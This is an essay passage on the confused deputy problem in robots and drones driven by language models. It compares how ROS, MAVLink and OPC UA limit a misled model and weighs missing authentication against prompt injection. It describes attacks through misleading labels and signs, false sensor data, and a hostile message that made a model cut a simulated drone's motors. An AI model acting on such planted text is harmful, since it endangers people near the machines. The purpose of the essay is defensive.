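Part of this threat is the confused deputy problem, in which somebody misleads a trusted program into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file in which the compiler should save debugging information. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

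No part had malfunctioned. The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights, and the compiler had no way to indicate whose authority it was using. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". Much the same happens when a warehouse robot obeys a label. The person who printed the label has no right to choose the robot's destination, but the middleware checks only the rights of the program that passes on the model's decision, and that program is allowed to choose it.

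Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for their own file instead of typing a file name. Customers would have no capability for the billing file, so they could not pass one, and the compiler would not have to determine whose authority applies.

David C argues that ordinary programs can be repaired this way, but that in language models the confusion can only be limited. The compiler handled its statistics and the customer's file in separate pieces of code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. But a model receives the operator's request and the label as one sequence of text.

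This is right about the model, but a designer can still limit its actions with something like a capability. AuthGuard-R's signed mission permits delivery only to station 101, so even a confused model has no permission for station 103 that it could misuse. The method works as long as the operator can specify the job in advance. If the mission allows delivery to any nurse station, the model is again choosing the destination under the operator's authority.

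David C also relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule suits an assistant that reads email from strangers, but a warehouse robot that applied it strictly would lose permission to move as soon as it read a supplier's label. Chepuri and Srivastava's version is more practical because it applies to individual values rather than the whole prompt. The robot can learn from camera text that a door is closed and update its position from a trusted sensor, but only the operator or a supervisor can change its destination.

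### What each protocol leaves to a misled model

The protocols differ a great deal in how much authority a confused model would have. The table assumes that the owner has switched on whatever protection the protocol offers, and that the model's program has valid credentials:

| | What the protocol verifies | What a misled model can still do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS 1 | Nothing about the sender | Publish to any topic, call any service, change any parameter | A separate gateway, if the model has no other route; the robot's own controller |
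| ROS 2 with SROS2 | The program's certificate, an unaltered message and permission for the topic | Send any value on the topics its program may use | Narrow topic permissions; a checking program between the model and the motors |
| MAVLink with signing | That the sender has the shared key and the message is unaltered and recent | Send every command, including one to stop the motors in flight | The autopilot's limits, which have known gaps; a gateway that alone holds the key; a safety pilot |
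| OPC UA with signing and user accounts | The program, the user, an unaltered message and permission for each item | Write any value the machine accepts and run any method its account allows | A narrow account; checks inside the methods; separate safety equipment |

Authentication alone does nothing to stop a misled model from sending harmful commands. MAVLink signing is very useful against a stranger with a radio, but it does not protect a drone from the mistakes of a language model that has the key. ROS 2 and OPC UA do better because they also check what each sender is allowed to do, and OPC UA can limit the model to a few methods that contain their own checks. None of the four can compare a command with what the operator asked for.

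The ROS 2 row applies only to robots whose owners have set up SROS2, since a default installation verifies as little as ROS 1.

### How much of this is new

A sceptic could say that good security engineers never trusted authenticated senders, and the official ROS 2 threat analysis supports this. Moulard, Hortala and colleagues (2019) also use STRIDE in *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model*, a draft last revised in January 2021. They list malicious components and stolen credentials among the threats, and they include a cloud service that sends the robot commands automatically among the outside parties. They advise that programs should not trust one another and should validate every message they receive.

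One of their examples comes very close to an attack on a language model. A robot follows an object and drives faster the further away the object is. A malicious program from an outside developer tracks the object. It makes the robot accelerate suddenly by reporting that the object is far away, and steers the robot left by reporting that the object is on the left. The tracker controls the robot through a false description of the world, as Dorzhiev's false range scans did years later, and never sends a movement command.

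Other work also assumes a compromised insider. Deng and colleagues gave their attacker a robot with a genuine certificate, and Xia and colleagues examined malicious packages inside a robot. Researchers were therefore studying untrusted but authenticated senders before language models began issuing the commands.

The sceptic's comparison with people is also fair. A hospital porter who saw a notice that a nurse station had closed might take the medicine to the next one, and would usually be right to do so. None of the studies of notes and signs gave the same text to human operators, so nobody knows how large the difference between people and models is. False sensor data can deceive people as well. According to the University of Texas's Cockrell School of Engineering, a team led by Todd Humphreys misled a yacht's navigation with false GPS signals. Humphreys said he had not known beforehand how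 feasible this was or how hard it would be to detect.

A human operator can make checks that a given model may not be able to. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which operators helped to detect false GPS signals by working out a drone's location from what they could see. A model with a camera and a map might learn to do this too. But a person at a control station can also phone someone to check, and can misdirect only a limited number of machines.

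The attacker no longer has to break in, which seems to be new. The insider in the older analyses had stolen a key, installed bad code or taken over a robot. Each of these leaves something for the owner to find and remove, so the remedies that Moulard and colleagues propose, such as signed programs, source code audits and revocable certificates, suit such attackers. An attacker who puts up a misleading sign can misdirect the robot without changing its program or stealing a key. When somebody takes the sign down, the robot works normally again, and an owner who inspects its software will find nothing wrong unless the text is still in the robot's memory.

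### Which problem is larger

For the machines in use today, missing authentication is arguably a more serious problem than text that tricks the model. Scans found ROS 1 masters that accepted commands from anyone who could reach them, 44% of the OPC UA servers in the 2020 study gave strangers access, and PX4 still accepts unsigned commands until somebody installs a key. An attacker who finds such a machine doesn't need to trick the model. Dorzhiev acknowledges that switching on SROS2 would stop the unauthorized messages that the range-sensor attack depends on.

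Missing authentication resembles SQL injection, the database flaw that David C compares with prompt injection. Programmers knew how to prevent SQL injection long before most websites did so, and it became rare only after about a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults. Robots and drones are still at the stage where the fix is known but not widely used, so the industry could remove a large part of the risk with methods it already has.

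The argument for separate defences is that a model can be misled even when every certificate is valid and every message is signed, so better authentication would not have changed any of the following results. Burbano and colleagues designed signs that misled systems for landing drones, driving and tracking, as well as their small robotic car. The attacks also worked in other languages and weather conditions and with other camera angles. The hostile message that led a model to cut a simulated drone's motors arrived through an authenticated connection. A conventional safety check cannot replace these defences, because it passed all 11 of Chepuri and Srivastava's safe but unauthorized actions.

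Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, and some of the robots had almost no other safeguards, so the rates may be too high for a well-designed product. The evidence for missing authentication is also limited. The two teams that scanned for ROS 1 found open machines, but neither they nor CISA reported real attacks. The studies of signs and notes are all experiments. In the official ROS 2 analysis, where risk scores run from 5 to 15, the two kinds of threat score similarly: 15 for an outsider who writes to a channel without permission, 14 for a malicious component and 13 for a program that sends wrong data by accident. Those scores are the contributors' judgements and predate ChatGPT.

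On present evidence, missing authentication is probably the larger problem across all machines, while unintended commands are the larger problem for a well-secured robot with a language model. In either case, an owner has to deal with authentication first, because a gateway in front of an open network protects very little. The next step is to narrow permissions, which limits what a thief with a stolen key or a misled model can do. Moulard and colleagues recommended narrow permissions only as a defense against stolen keys.

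Defences that compare a command with the operator's intention are necessary only when a model issues the commands, and they depend on someone writing that intention down completely. In an early test of AuthGuard-R, the planner proposed returning to base, which the robot should have done only when its battery was low. The signed mission omitted that condition, so the gate allowed the action. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate refused the same action.
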